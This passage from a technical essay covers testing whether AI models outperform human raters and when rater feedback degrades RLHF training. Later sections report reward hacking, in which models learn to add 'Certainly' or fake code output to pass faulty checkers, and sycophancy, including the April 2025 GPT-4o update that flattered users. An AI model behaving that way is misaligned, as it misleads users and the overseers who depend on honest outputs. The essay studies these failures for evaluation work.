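2. Find the share of items on which the model matched the others at least as well as the person did, and the share on which the person matched them at least as well as the model did. Ties count for both.
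3. Subtract an allowance, ε, from the person's share, because people cost more than models. The model wins if its share is significantly above what is left.
4. Do the same for every annotator, with a statistical correction for running several tests.
5. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

On nine of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues tried, at least one of six models passed the test with at least one prompt. The test lets a model score slightly below a person, by an allowance ε, so a pass is not in itself evidence that the model has surpassed its raters. If ε is 0.1, a model with a share of 0.80 can pass against a person with 0.85.

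The test also cannot detect that a model is right when all the annotators are wrong. Suppose three annotators share a misconception about 20 of 100 items and each makes five separate mistakes on the other 80, so each is 75% accurate. When one annotator is set aside, a model that never errs matches the other two at least as well as that annotator does on 80 items, while the annotator matches them at least as well as the model does on 95. With an ε of 0.1, the perfect model loses to all three annotators. A model that shared the misconception but made no other mistakes would pass.

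The test from Calderon and colleagues uses the remaining human raters as the standard. Passing it is therefore a good reason to replace a typical rater with the model if the purpose is to reproduce what raters collectively think, but it can't establish that the model is better than all of them. Calderon and colleagues also describe a version that compares the model with a single expert. This raises the standard to the expert's level, but a pass still can't establish that the model is better than the expert.

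The original test requires the same people to label all the items, which crowdworkers rarely do. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) is a variant without this requirement. It draws a random sample of items, takes, say, three human labels for each and measures how well they agree. It then replaces one of the three with the model's label and measures agreement again. The test repeats this many times, and the model passes if the researcher can be confident that the swap doesn't reduce agreement by more than a set margin. The default margin allows disagreement to grow by a tenth, so if agreement among people is 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, it may fall to 0.56.

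Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets, 11 of which did not meet the older tests' requirements. Models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs, and in 95 when each used its best prompt. A pass therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) found that small changes in prompts or the choice of model could shift the results of labelling business texts by 12 to 85 percentage points.

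The variant still measures success by human agreement, and Omar and colleagues advise using it only when that agreement is at least 0.2. Below that level, there is too little agreement between people's labels for a model to preserve. The astronomy labels, at 0.17, would probably not qualify.

### Catching a model in a contradiction

Agreement is little help once a model can correctly answer questions that no rater can. But people who can't judge any single answer may still be able to see that two answers conflict. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) ask a model questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, such as being equal or adding up to one, and check whether the model's answers are related in that way too. If they aren't, at least one of them is wrong, although the check can't identify which.

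Chess is a good test because programs have long been far better at it than people. In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board does not change who should win. Fluri and colleagues transformed 200,000 such positions and used the program Leela Chess Zero to evaluate each version on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). The evaluations differed by more than 0.25 for 0.6% of positions and by more than 0.5 for 0.09%. A beginner could recognise these differences as errors. Searching specifically for such errors found up to nine times as many as random sampling.

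The researchers also tested language models that are now obsolete. When they asked GPT-4 for the probability of an event and, separately, of its opposite, the sum differed from one by more than 0.2 in 10.9% of cases. For 78 of 1,560 suspects, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused bail based on the original criminal record but granted it when the researchers made the record worse.

A model's contradictions set an upper limit on its accuracy. Suppose a model judges pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, and gives both statements the same verdict in 12% of pairs. One of the two verdicts in each of those pairs is wrong, so at least 6% of all its verdicts are wrong. Its accuracy on these statements is therefore at most 94%, even if an estimate based on its agreement with other raters is 98%. Researchers can calculate a limit for human raters in the same way by showing them the two statements at different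 times.

Passing a consistency check doesn't guarantee that a model is accurate. A forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance never contradicts itself about an event and its opposite, and a chess program that calls every position a draw would give a board and its rotation the same evaluation. Passing one check also doesn't imply passing others. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider the opposite question before answering, its failures on opposite events fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its failures on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

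Gorbett and colleagues measured how many shared errors such checks miss. They gave models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error, which can be detected without knowing which number is larger. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are as consistent as correct ones, and the check misses the error. For models' written verdicts, the check caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted, depending on the dataset. It would catch the fewest for models trained to answer such pairs consistently, because almost all of their remaining errors would produce no contradiction.

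## Locating the crossover within one domain

Agreement, audits and false approval rates all describe a particular set of items. To find when a model surpassed its raters, a developer has to decide which items to group together, adjudicate enough disagreements to rule out chance, and repeat the measurement with each new release.

### Drawing the boundary

Ideally, the performance gap between the raters and the model is about the same throughout a domain. Dividing items by subject alone seldom achieves this, because the type of task also matters. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) tested people and models on questions about collections of documents. The people and Google's Gemini 3 Pro both got about 82% right, but they often succeeded on different questions (kappa = 0.24). Misunderstanding the text accounted for 64% of the failures that only people made. Of the failures that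 only the model made, 43% were in finding the right text and 43% were in understanding it. A developer who measured finding and understanding separately might see people ahead at one and the model ahead at the other.

Difficulty is harder to use as a boundary because different things are difficult for people and for models. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), a study of French trivia questions, models beat people on the six topics where models scored highest, and people beat models on the six where models scored lowest. This reversal is partly a result of choosing the topics by the models' scores. But on the six low-scoring topics, people's scores fell gradually from beginner to expert questions, while the models stayed close to random guessing even on beginner questions. A label such as "beginner" would therefore be a poor guide to where the model fails.

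*BenGER* (2026), a study of German legal problems, found that an AI judge passed a formal test for replacing a human reviewer when people had written the solutions, but failed it when language models had. A test used to make decisions about training should therefore use outputs of the model being trained.

If a domain is defined too broadly, its average can hide a part where raters are still ahead. Suppose a model and its raters disagree on 200 answers to tenants' questions. The model wins 112 of the 160 disagreements about national law but only 12 of the 40 about local practice. Its overall win share is 62%, even though the raters win 70% of the disagreements about local practice.

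A developer should decide how to divide the data before seeing whether the model or the raters did better, because anyone who tries enough divisions will eventually find a part where one side seems to be ahead. A developer can also divide items by the model's confidence, but this is more useful for deciding which items to send to people.

### How many disagreements to adjudicate

Only disagreements affect which side is more accurate, so the sample size is a number of disagreements. If the model's true win share is w, the number needed to distinguish it from 50% is

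n = (z₁ × 0.5 + z₂ × √(w(1 − w)))² / (w − 0.5)².

Here z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided error rate of 5%, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size). For a win share of 60%, n is (0.98 + 0.41)² / 0.01, or about 194.

| True win share | Disagreements needed | Answers to rate if 20% are disputed | Answers to rate if 5% are disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 3,915 | 15,660 |
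| 60% | 194 | 970 | 3,880 |
| 70% | 47 | 235 | 940 |

A 60% win share matters less when disagreements are rare, so the last column is less discouraging than it looks. That share gives the model a lead of four percentage points in accuracy if the two sides disagree on 20% of answers, but only one point if they disagree on 5%. The developer needs roughly 7.8 × (d/L)² adjudications to detect a lead of size L when the disagreement rate is d. Detecting a four-point lead therefore takes about 195 adjudications at a disagreement rate of 20% and about 12 at 5%.

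Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, proves a similar relationship for comparisons between two versions of a model. Adjudicating only the disagreements reduces the number of labels by a factor of about 1/d compared with labelling items at random. If d is smaller than the smallest lead that matters, adjudication is unnecessary because the lead can't exceed d. Disagreements between two models are easy to find, but a person has to rate every answer before anyone knows where the person and the model disagree. With raters, the method therefore saves experts' time.

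Small domains often have too few disagreements. If a domain has 300 answers and 20% are disputed, the 60 disagreements give 80% power only when the model's true win share is at least 68%. If the model wins 33 of the 60, the 95% interval for its win share runs from 42% to 67%, so the developer should call the result undecided rather than conclude that the two sides are equal. More data would help. Merging the domain with a similar one would also help, but it could hide a difference between them.

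Running many tests at once requires still more disagreements. Balachandran divides the permitted error equally between the parts of a domain, so ten parts with a combined error rate of 5% get 0.5% each. Detecting a 60% win share then takes about 330 disagreements in each part, or 3,300 altogether.

### More items or more raters

A developer with a fixed number of ratings can spread them over more items or collect more ratings per item. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes simulations at Google that compared ways of dividing the ratings, using real ratings of toxic comments and other subjective material. Adding items generally helped more when the aim was to match the majority vote, while adding raters per item, often to more than ten, helped more when the aim was to capture the range of opinion.

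Korn and Welty suggest that about 1,000 ratings can be enough. The underlying paper, *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026), claims only that 1,000 or fewer were enough for every dataset on at least one measure. A follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), points out that earlier simulations treated ratings of different items as independent, even though the same people usually rate many items. When the researchers accounted for this in one dataset of toxic comments, the number of ratings needed to compare two models by accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. One of the simulated models was also much worse than the other, because 30% of its responses were changed at random. Successive releases of a real model may differ by far less.

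The reason for these results is easier to see from the variance of an average rating. With N items, K ratings per item and R different raters, it is approximately

(variance between items) / N + (variance between raters) / R + (leftover variance) / (N × K).

If N × K is fixed, raising K lowers N and makes the first term larger. The second term shrinks only with more raters. The best way to measure rater accuracy on a fixed budget is therefore usually to collect one rating for each of many items and spread the ratings over many people.

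Relying on one judge is risky even with unlimited items. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that on three of four benchmarks, two AI judges with 30 items gave more reliable results than one judge could with any number of items. The size of this problem varied with the judges, though. With a newer set of six, a single judge could reach conventional reliability on three of the four benchmarks.

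The choice is similar for adjudicators. Suppose each picks the wrong side 20% of the time, which makes a true win share of 60% look like 56%. Detecting it takes 543 disagreements with one adjudicator each, or 311 disagreements and 933 judgments with a majority vote of three independent adjudicators. Using one adjudicator per item is better when there are plenty of disagreements, because it takes fewer judgments, but a domain with only 350 disagreements calls for three.

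### Correcting for known error rates

Experts can check only a small share of a model's answers, but an AI judge can check all of them. If the judge flags a share h of wrong answers and a share g of right ones, and a share u of all answers are wrong, it will flag

q = g + (h − g)u,

which rearranges to u = (q − g) / (h − g). Suppose that a judge flags 20% of answers, including 70% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. Then about 17% of the answers are wrong. But if the judge actually flags 15% of right answers, only 9% are wrong, so a modest mistake about g nearly halves the estimate.

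*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) takes this uncertainty into account. The method uses a small set of answers labelled by both experts and the judge, and a much larger set labelled only by the judge. It looks for the values of u, h and g that make all these labels most probable, but restricts h and g to ranges calculated from the expert-labelled set. For example, if the judge flagged 28 of 40 answers that experts considered wrong, h must lie between about 61% and 77%. More expert labels narrow the range.

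Limiting the rates reduced the mean squared error of the estimate by up to about 9% compared with methods without limits, on data about toxic comments and unsafe answers. Estimating the rates separately for different parts of the data reduced the error by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when expert labels were scarce. The estimate will be biased if the limits exclude the true rates, and the method assumes that the expert labels are correct.

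The same formula can correct human ratings, with h equal to one minus the false approval rate. A developer would have to remeasure the error rates for each domain and each release, because these rates can change as the model improves.

### Testing at every release

A developer may check the results repeatedly while adjudications for one release come in, and stop when the difference becomes significant. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated that in a medical trial of equally good treatments, testing the accumulating data at the 5% level gives a 13% chance of at least one false alarm after four tests and 19% after ten. To correct for four tests, Pocock requires significance at the 1.82% level each time.

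Each test of a new release with fresh data is another chance for a false alarm. If that chance is 5% per test, ten independent tests have about a 40% chance of producing at least one.

A *sequential test* solves the first problem by remaining valid whenever the developer stops. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, construct one from bets. A simplified version for win shares goes like this:

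1. Start with $1. Before each adjudication, bet a fifth of the current money at even odds that the model will win.
2. Add a fifth after a win and subtract a fifth after a loss.
3. Declare the model ahead if the money reaches $40.

If the model's true win share is 50% or less, the bets don't make money on average, and the chance of ever reaching $40 is at most 1 in 40. A second series of bets, on the raters, tests for the opposite result, and the combined error rate is at most 5%. If the true win share is 60%, the test takes a little under 190 adjudications on average, about as many as the fixed sample. At 70% it takes about 60, and the developer doesn't have to know the win share beforehand. At 55%, betting a fifth of the money is too much, so the money hardly grows. Practical methods therefore adjust the size of the bets.

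Zhou and colleagues designed their full method to decide whether a model update is better than, worse than, or within a chosen tolerance of the old version. The "within tolerance" verdict would also be useful near a crossover, because it distinguishes "about equal" from "not enough data".

For the second problem, Balachandran divides one error allowance among the releases. With four planned releases and a total of 5%, each gets 1.25%. If the series has no planned end, each release's allowance can shrink with the square of its number so that the total never exceeds 5%. The tenth release then gets a hundredth of the first one's allowance, but at the same win share a betting test needs only a little over twice as many adjudications as for the first.

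A genuine alarm shows that the crossover has happened, but not when. *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (Saha and Ramdas, 2025) explains this limit and describes how to calculate which points remain plausible. However, the method assumes a single switch from one pattern to another, whereas AI models may overtake raters gradually. A simpler approach is to find the last release at which the whole interval for the win share is below 50% and the first at which it is all above 50%. If the win share only rises, the crossover came after the first of these releases and no later than the second.

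### An invented example over four releases

Suppose a developer wants to know when a model surpasses its raters at judging whether two medicines are safe to take together (all figures here are invented). Each release of the model answers 1,000 new questions from the public. Non-expert raters with web access accept or reject each answer, and so does another copy of the model. Pharmacists then decide whether each answer is right, without seeing either verdict.

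For the last row of the table, the developer also trains two copies of each release, one with the raters' feedback and one without. Pharmacists then grade both copies' answers to 2,000 other questions. The brackets show 98.75% intervals, so that the four intervals in each row have at least a 95% chance of all containing the true values.

| | Release 1 | Release 2 | Release 3 | Release 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
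| Model's answers that are correct | 70% (66–73) | 80% (77–83) | 86% (83–89) | 90% (87–92) |
| Rater accuracy | 84.0% (81–87) | 84.0% (81–87) | 84.4% (81–87) | 84.8% (82–87) |
| Model accuracy as a judge | 76.0% (72–79) | 82.0% (79–85) | 86.4% (83–89) | 90.8% (88–93) |
| Raters' false approval rate | 30% (24–37) | 40% (32–49) | 50% (40–60) | 62% (50–73) |
| Disagreements the model wins | 80 of 240 | 100 of 220 | 110 of 200 | 130 of 200 |
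| Model's win share | 33% (26–41) | 45% (37–54) | 55% (46–64) | 65% (56–73) |
| Effect of feedback on correct answers, in points | +5.0 (3.2 to 6.8) | +3.0 (1.2 to 4.8) | +0.8 (−1.0 to 2.6) | −2.6 (−4.4 to −0.8) |

The model passes the three points at different releases:

- **Performance crossover: release 1 or earlier.** When raters answer the first set of questions themselves, they get 62% right, compared with the model's 70%. Only data from older models could date this more precisely.
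- **Judging crossover: probably release 3, but possibly 2 or 4.** The win share is clearly below 50% at release 1 and clearly above it at release 4. If it is really 55% at release 3, showing this at the stricter error rate would take about 1,100 disagreements, and so about 5,600 answers.
- **Harm threshold: probably release 4, but possibly 3.** Feedback clearly helps at release 2 and clearly does harm at release 4. The intervals ignore chance differences between training runs, so the developer should repeat the training before relying on this.

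In this example, rater accuracy gives no warning, and correcting for rater mistakes with old error rates would underestimate how often the model is wrong. At release 4, raters reject 12.8% of answers, while 10% are actually wrong. If the developer corrects the 12.8% figure with the error rates from release 1, the estimate is only about 5%.

The developer should also check that the model isn't scoring higher than the raters just by approving more answers, since approving every answer at release 4 would score 90%. If the model approves 40% of wrong answers and 94% of right ones, compared with the raters' 62% and 90%, it is better both at rejecting wrong answers and at approving right ones.

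### When the signals conflict

Experts can agree with the raters on most answers even when the model wins most of its disagreements with the raters, because most answers are easy enough for everyone to agree on. At release 4, the pharmacists agree with the raters on 85% of answers and with the model on 91%. The rate of agreement between experts and raters therefore means little without the corresponding rate for the model.

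If the adjudicators side with the model but a separate panel of experts really does agree more with the raters, the panel may have rated overall quality while the adjudicators checked facts. In that case, the model can be ahead on facts while the raters are ahead on what makes an answer helpful. Alternatively, the panel may share the raters' misconceptions, or the model's arguments may have persuaded the adjudicators.

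The developer can repeat the blind audit with new experts, also hiding both sides' arguments and giving everyone the same instructions and references. A calculation or a recorded outcome should outweigh the opinions of both groups. If the experts remain divided and nothing else can settle the matter, the developer should not declare a crossover.

Agreement between raters and the model may also fall while the win share stays the same. One reason may be that newer models' answers are closer in quality. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that human and AI judges agreed less when comparing only the best systems than when comparing very different ones. Having the same raters judge some older, more distinct pairs would help show whether the raters have changed or the comparisons have become harder.

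The false approval rate can rise while raters still judge more accurately than the model, as they probably do at release 2. At release 3, the model probably judges better than its raters, but their feedback still seems to help slightly, perhaps because they catch some errors that it misses.

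## When rater feedback makes training worse

In the invented example about medicines, the model judged answers better than its raters by release 3, but their feedback still seemed to help. Both can be true because RLHF rewards the answers raters prefer, regardless of whether the model is a better judge than they are. Feedback helps if the answers raters favour are better than the ones they don't. So raters who pick the better of two answers 65% of the time can still improve a model that would pick it 95% of the time.

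### The condition for harm

Let R be the reward an answer receives and V its true quality. Perfectly optimized RLHF, with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by e^(βR), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. A larger β means that training pushes harder towards high rewards.

When β is small, e^(βR) is approximately 1 + βR, and the average quality of the model's answers changes by about

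β × Cov(R, V).

The covariance of reward R and quality V, Cov(R, V), is the average of R × V minus the product of their averages, taken over the answers the model gives to a prompt. It is positive if better answers tend to get higher rewards. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that slight training raises or lowers the average of any bounded feature of an answer according to the sign of that feature's covariance with reward. Quality can be one such feature, so slight training helps while ratings and quality are positively correlated and does harm once the correlation is negative.

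The correlation has to hold for the answers the model gives now, and training changes those. Suppose a model gives three kinds of answer to a question, and raters are most impressed by a rare kind that is polished but wrong:

| Answer | Reward | Quality | Share before training | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | 0 | 0 | 40% | 18% | 6% | 1% |
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 55% | 66% | 56% | 35% |
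| Polished but wrong | 2 | 0 | 5% | 16% | 38% | 64% |

Training helps at first because it mostly replaces nonsense with correct answers. Just after β = 1, the covariance turns negative, and by β = 3 the model is much worse than before training. The raters' standards stay the same throughout, but in pairs where one answer is better, the better answer has the higher reward 89% of the time before training and 2% of the time at β = 3.

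### What this means for rater accuracy

If raters simply accept or reject answers, the reward is 1 or 0. Using the earlier symbols, with a share c of answers correct, a share a of correct answers approved and a false approval rate f, the covariance is

c(1 − c)(a − f).

So a little training helps as long as raters approve correct answers at a higher rate (a) than wrong ones (f). *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the same boundary for training on pass-or-fail rewards and tests it by corrupting the rewards of a small model learning to write Python. The model improved when a was above f and got worse when a was below f. In the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, a ended up below f.

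The factor c(1 − c) shrinks as c approaches 1. In the medicines example, the covariance falls from 0.126 at release 1 to 0.025 at release 4, so most of the benefit disappears before any harm begins. Because the covariance is still positive at release 4, the 2.6-point loss there can't come from the first small steps of training. It must come from training that went further, as in the table above, or from a reward model that learned the ratings badly.

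For pairwise ratings, suppose that raters pick the better answer with probability q, however large the difference in quality. The answers they choose are then better than the ones they reject by an average of

(2q − 1) × the average quality gap.

Suppose the two answers in a pair differ in quality by 10 points on average, and raters choose the better one with probability q. If q is 0.6, the chosen answers are on average 2 points better than the rejected ones. This gain is zero at q = 0.5 and negative below that.

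Real raters may be better at some gaps than others, and then overall accuracy can mislead. Suppose that 80% of pairs differ by one point and raters get 80% of these right. The other 20% differ by ten points, because one answer contains a dangerous error that is hard to see, and raters get only 30% of these right. Their overall accuracy is 70%, but the chosen answers are worse on average, by 0.32 points:

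0.8 × 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × (−0.4) × 10 = −0.32.

Raters with 45% accuracy could likewise do some good if they caught the worst errors and were wrong mainly about trivial differences.

### Absolute and relative harm

Beyond the harm threshold, rater feedback does *absolute harm*: it makes the model worse. Feedback does *relative harm* when it improves the model less than an available substitute would, such as expert ratings or, in some cases, labels produced without human supervision. Relative harm can begin much earlier, because it requires only that a better substitute be available.

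Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, compared training on data containing real human mistakes with training on a corrected version. They checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and found that 372 (62%) needed correcting. Five models trained on the original examples were 5% to 12% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones. This doesn't show that the original labels were worse than having no labels.

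In their mathematics experiments, a model rewarded for matching random numbers also ended up less accurate than before training. A model rewarded for matching plausible wrong answers written by a model did better than the original with one attempt per problem, but worse when both had several attempts, so training had narrowed the range of problems it could solve. These rewards came from faulty answer keys, but someone testing raters' feedback would also have to choose how many attempts to allow.

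### Random errors

Random errors are easier to tolerate because they don't consistently favour any kind of answer. If each label is flipped with probability p, a preference that would have had probability P appears in the data with probability

p + (1 − 2p)P.

With 30% of labels flipped, a 90% preference looks like a 66% preference. The preferred response is still the same, so a reward model can learn the preference with enough data.

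Two sets of experiments from 2024 are consistent with this, although the models are now obsolete. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped 30% of the labels in four preference datasets. Their reward models kept 79% to 95% of their original accuracy, but their predicted probabilities moved towards 50%. The true share of wrong labels was probably above 30%, because the datasets already contained mistakes. If a quarter of the labels were already wrong, flipping 30% would have made 40% wrong.

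In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) treated a large reward model's preference labels as the truth. They corrupted some of these labels, trained a smaller model on them to summarise posts or hold a conversation, and measured how often its answers beat those of the untrained version. Below 30% noise, ten more points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model when 45% of the labels were wrong, but made it worse at 50%.

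Gao and colleagues also tried noise that was more common when two answers were close in quality, and it made little difference. However, none of their types of noise favoured a particular kind of wrong answer, so the experiments provide little evidence about raters who share a misconception.

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, provide a theory for methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. If good and bad answers are well separated in the model's internal representation, its error rate can stay near zero up to a noise level just below 50%. The more data there is, the closer to 50% that limit gets. For answers that are less well separated, the amount of data needed grows at least in proportion to

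1 / (1 − 2ε)²,

where ε is the noise rate. Going from 30% to 45% noise therefore takes about 16 times as much data, and at 50% no amount is enough. The theory assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong, and it doesn't cover RLHF that collects new ratings as the model changes.

More recent experiments on code also found that random errors did little damage until they were very common. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, sometimes reversed the rewards for a whole group of answers to the same problem. If this happens with probability p, the average training update is multiplied by 1 − 2p, or 2q − 1 where q = 1 − p. Average scores were within one point of normal at the noise rates tested up to 20%, about two points lower at 30%, and substantially lower at 40%. The researchers drew new errors each time a problem came up, whereas a rater with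 a blind spot makes the same error every time.

### Systematic errors

When raters share a mistake, more data only makes the reward model surer of it.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error by training models on arithmetic problems with a faulty automatic checker. Random errors mostly delayed learning. In other runs, the checker accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model added it to the start of its answers and stopped improving early. When the word was "python", the model learned to write what looked like code and make up the output. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, give the final accuracies as 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% for a sound checker.

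The checker might accept very few wrong answers at the start because the model hadn't yet learned what triggered the checker's mistake, but accuracy could still collapse later. A developer who measured the error rate only before training would have had no warning. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of errors matters more than their rate.

Those studies mostly concern automatic checkers, but a systematic preference among raters could have similar effects in RLHF, at least between rounds of rating. The model trains against a reward model that stays fixed until someone retrains it on new ratings. Raters might notice that every answer now begins the same way and become suspicious, but this wouldn't change the reward model until it was retrained.

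Shapira and colleagues studied one such preference, for *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is false. Raters may reward it because agreement feels supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. The researchers wrote prompts in which a user suggested a wrong answer, then used public reward models to score 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for about 30% to 40% of prompts.

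They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher and fell on the others. Because the reward model made answers less truthful in one group and more truthful in the other, its average effect would be a poor guide to either. The scored replies came from a model instructed to agree or to correct, so the 30% to 40% figure is only a rough guide to how often the problem arises in ordinary use.

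### How noisy are real ratings?

An estimate of a real dataset's noise rate helps only if it is reliable and separates random errors from systematic ones, and recent estimates do neither very well.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimated the share of wrong labels in five public datasets:

| Dataset | Source of labels | Estimated noise |
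|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 47.77% |

These figures come from Cleanlab, a program that flags labels as probably wrong, rather than from people rechecking the answers. Pan and colleagues also scored answers one at a time, whereas HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two answers people preferred, so a good answer that lost to a better one can look like a labelling error.

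The figure for SHP is especially doubtful. If 47.77% of its labels were random mistakes, no reward model could match more than about 52% of its labels. But Gao and colleagues list a reward model that disagreed with only 26.3% of them. Either most of the flagged labels are fine or the mistakes are systematic enough for a model to predict, and these explanations have opposite implications for training.

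Comparing people with experts gives another kind of estimate. Gao and colleagues cite figures of 19% to 37% for crowdworkers on a set of chatbot conversations, but differences of taste can inflate these figures too.

A third approach is to check whether raters agree with themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for cases where the same person had rated two very similar items on a 100-point scale. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of cases in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots, and 35.7% in PluriHarms, a dataset about harmful requests. One person scored the reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

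In PluriHarms, the less consistent raters scored requests as 13.2 points less harmful on average, and leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. More ratings from the same mix of people wouldn't remove this systematic difference. However, Ghafouri and colleagues did not establish which raters were right, or whether leaving some out would improve a reward model.

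The rates of inconsistency are also uncertain. The PluriHarms comparison used only seven pairs of requests, and in four of them the two requests differed in ways that should have changed the score. In the three pairs whose requests were equivalent, 29.2% of ratings differed by more than 15 points.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of user feedback apparently making a deployed model worse is an update to GPT-4o, a model in OpenAI's ChatGPT. The details below come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

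The update changed several things at once, including how the model used memory of earlier conversations and how recent its data were. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually.

Before release, the combined model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations and in A/B tests, which compared the reactions of a small share of users who tried it with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. The company decided to trust the positive results from users, a decision it later called wrong.

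The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI attributes only part of this to user feedback. It says the thumbs data is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that it sometimes favours agreeable answers, which probably amplified the problem. It also says the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In some cases memory made the effects worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and its account doesn't include a model trained the same way but without the thumbs data.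 The case is therefore good evidence that the combined changes did harm, but weaker evidence about the thumbs data alone.

The covariance condition suggests how a useful signal could have contributed. If the total reward is R₁ + wR₂, where R₂ is the thumbs reward and w its weight, then

Cov(R₁ + wR₂, V) = Cov(R₁, V) + w × Cov(R₂, V).

When users ask for help fixing a spreadsheet, they probably press thumbs-down if the formula fails, so the last term is positive. When they want support for a reckless decision, the term may be negative, and with a large enough w it would outweigh the main reward. The thumbs data could therefore have helped on average while making personal advice worse.

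Lack of expertise can't fully explain this. Recognising flattery takes no professional training, and experts may enjoy being agreed with as much as anyone. The buttons recorded whether users liked an answer, not whether it served them well, so replacing ordinary users with specialists might not have helped much if they were asked the same question. The A/B tests had the same weakness because they also measured what users liked.

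### Testing with and without the ratings

A developer who wants to know whether a domain's ratings do harm can train the model both ways, as in the medicines example:

1. Start several copies from the same version of the model. Train some with the domain's ratings and some without, keeping everything else the same, including the amount of training.
2. To measure relative harm, train a third group with the best available substitute for the ratings.
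3. Repeat each kind of training with different random seeds, because two runs with identical settings can still give different results.
4. Compare the models on new questions from the domain, scored against ground truth. The scores must not come from the same raters or from a reward model trained on their ratings.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports a closely related experiment on code, with preregistered hypotheses and a preregistered margin for the main comparison. Small models were trained to solve programming tasks. Half the runs used the original tests as the reward, about three per task, which let some wrong programs pass. The other half used about a hundred extra tests per task instead. After 400 training steps with five seeds each, the models trained on the original tests were 0.20 percentage points behind on new tasks, with an upper bound of 0.75 points on the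 gap. Both groups improved on the starting model, so the experiment tested relative harm.

Computing is the main expense. In the experiments by Plesner and colleagues, one run with a model of 8 billion parameters took about 64 hours on a high-end graphics processor, so two groups of five runs would take 640 hours. Even with three to six runs per setting, the 95% interval for the effect of 20% noise extended from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Narrowing it to one point either way would take roughly five times as many runs. For the largest models, even a few full runs may be too expensive.

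Testing a smaller model takes less compute but may give the wrong result, because raters can probably still see a small model's mistakes. A better way to save compute is to estimate the covariance before training, by sampling several answers per prompt from the current model and checking whether the better ones get higher rewards. This predicts only the effect of slight training. Picking the highest-rated of many answers, as Shapira and colleagues did, gives some idea of what stronger training would do.

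The full test can also miss serious errors. In Zhang's main experiment, about 48% of the wrongly rewarded programs contained real bugs, but the average score barely reflected this. An average loss of 0.2 points could be spread evenly across tasks or come from a 20-point loss on 1% of them. The difference would matter a great deal if that 1% were questions about drug overdoses. The developer should therefore record the severity of each error in the ground truth and separately check the kinds of question that raters are known to judge poorly.

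A short test can also miss harm that begins late. Gupta and Joshi describe cases in which the reward and true performance diverged only after 250 or 450 steps. Zhang found no growth in wrongly rewarded programs even after doubling the training length, but tested only small models on short tasks.

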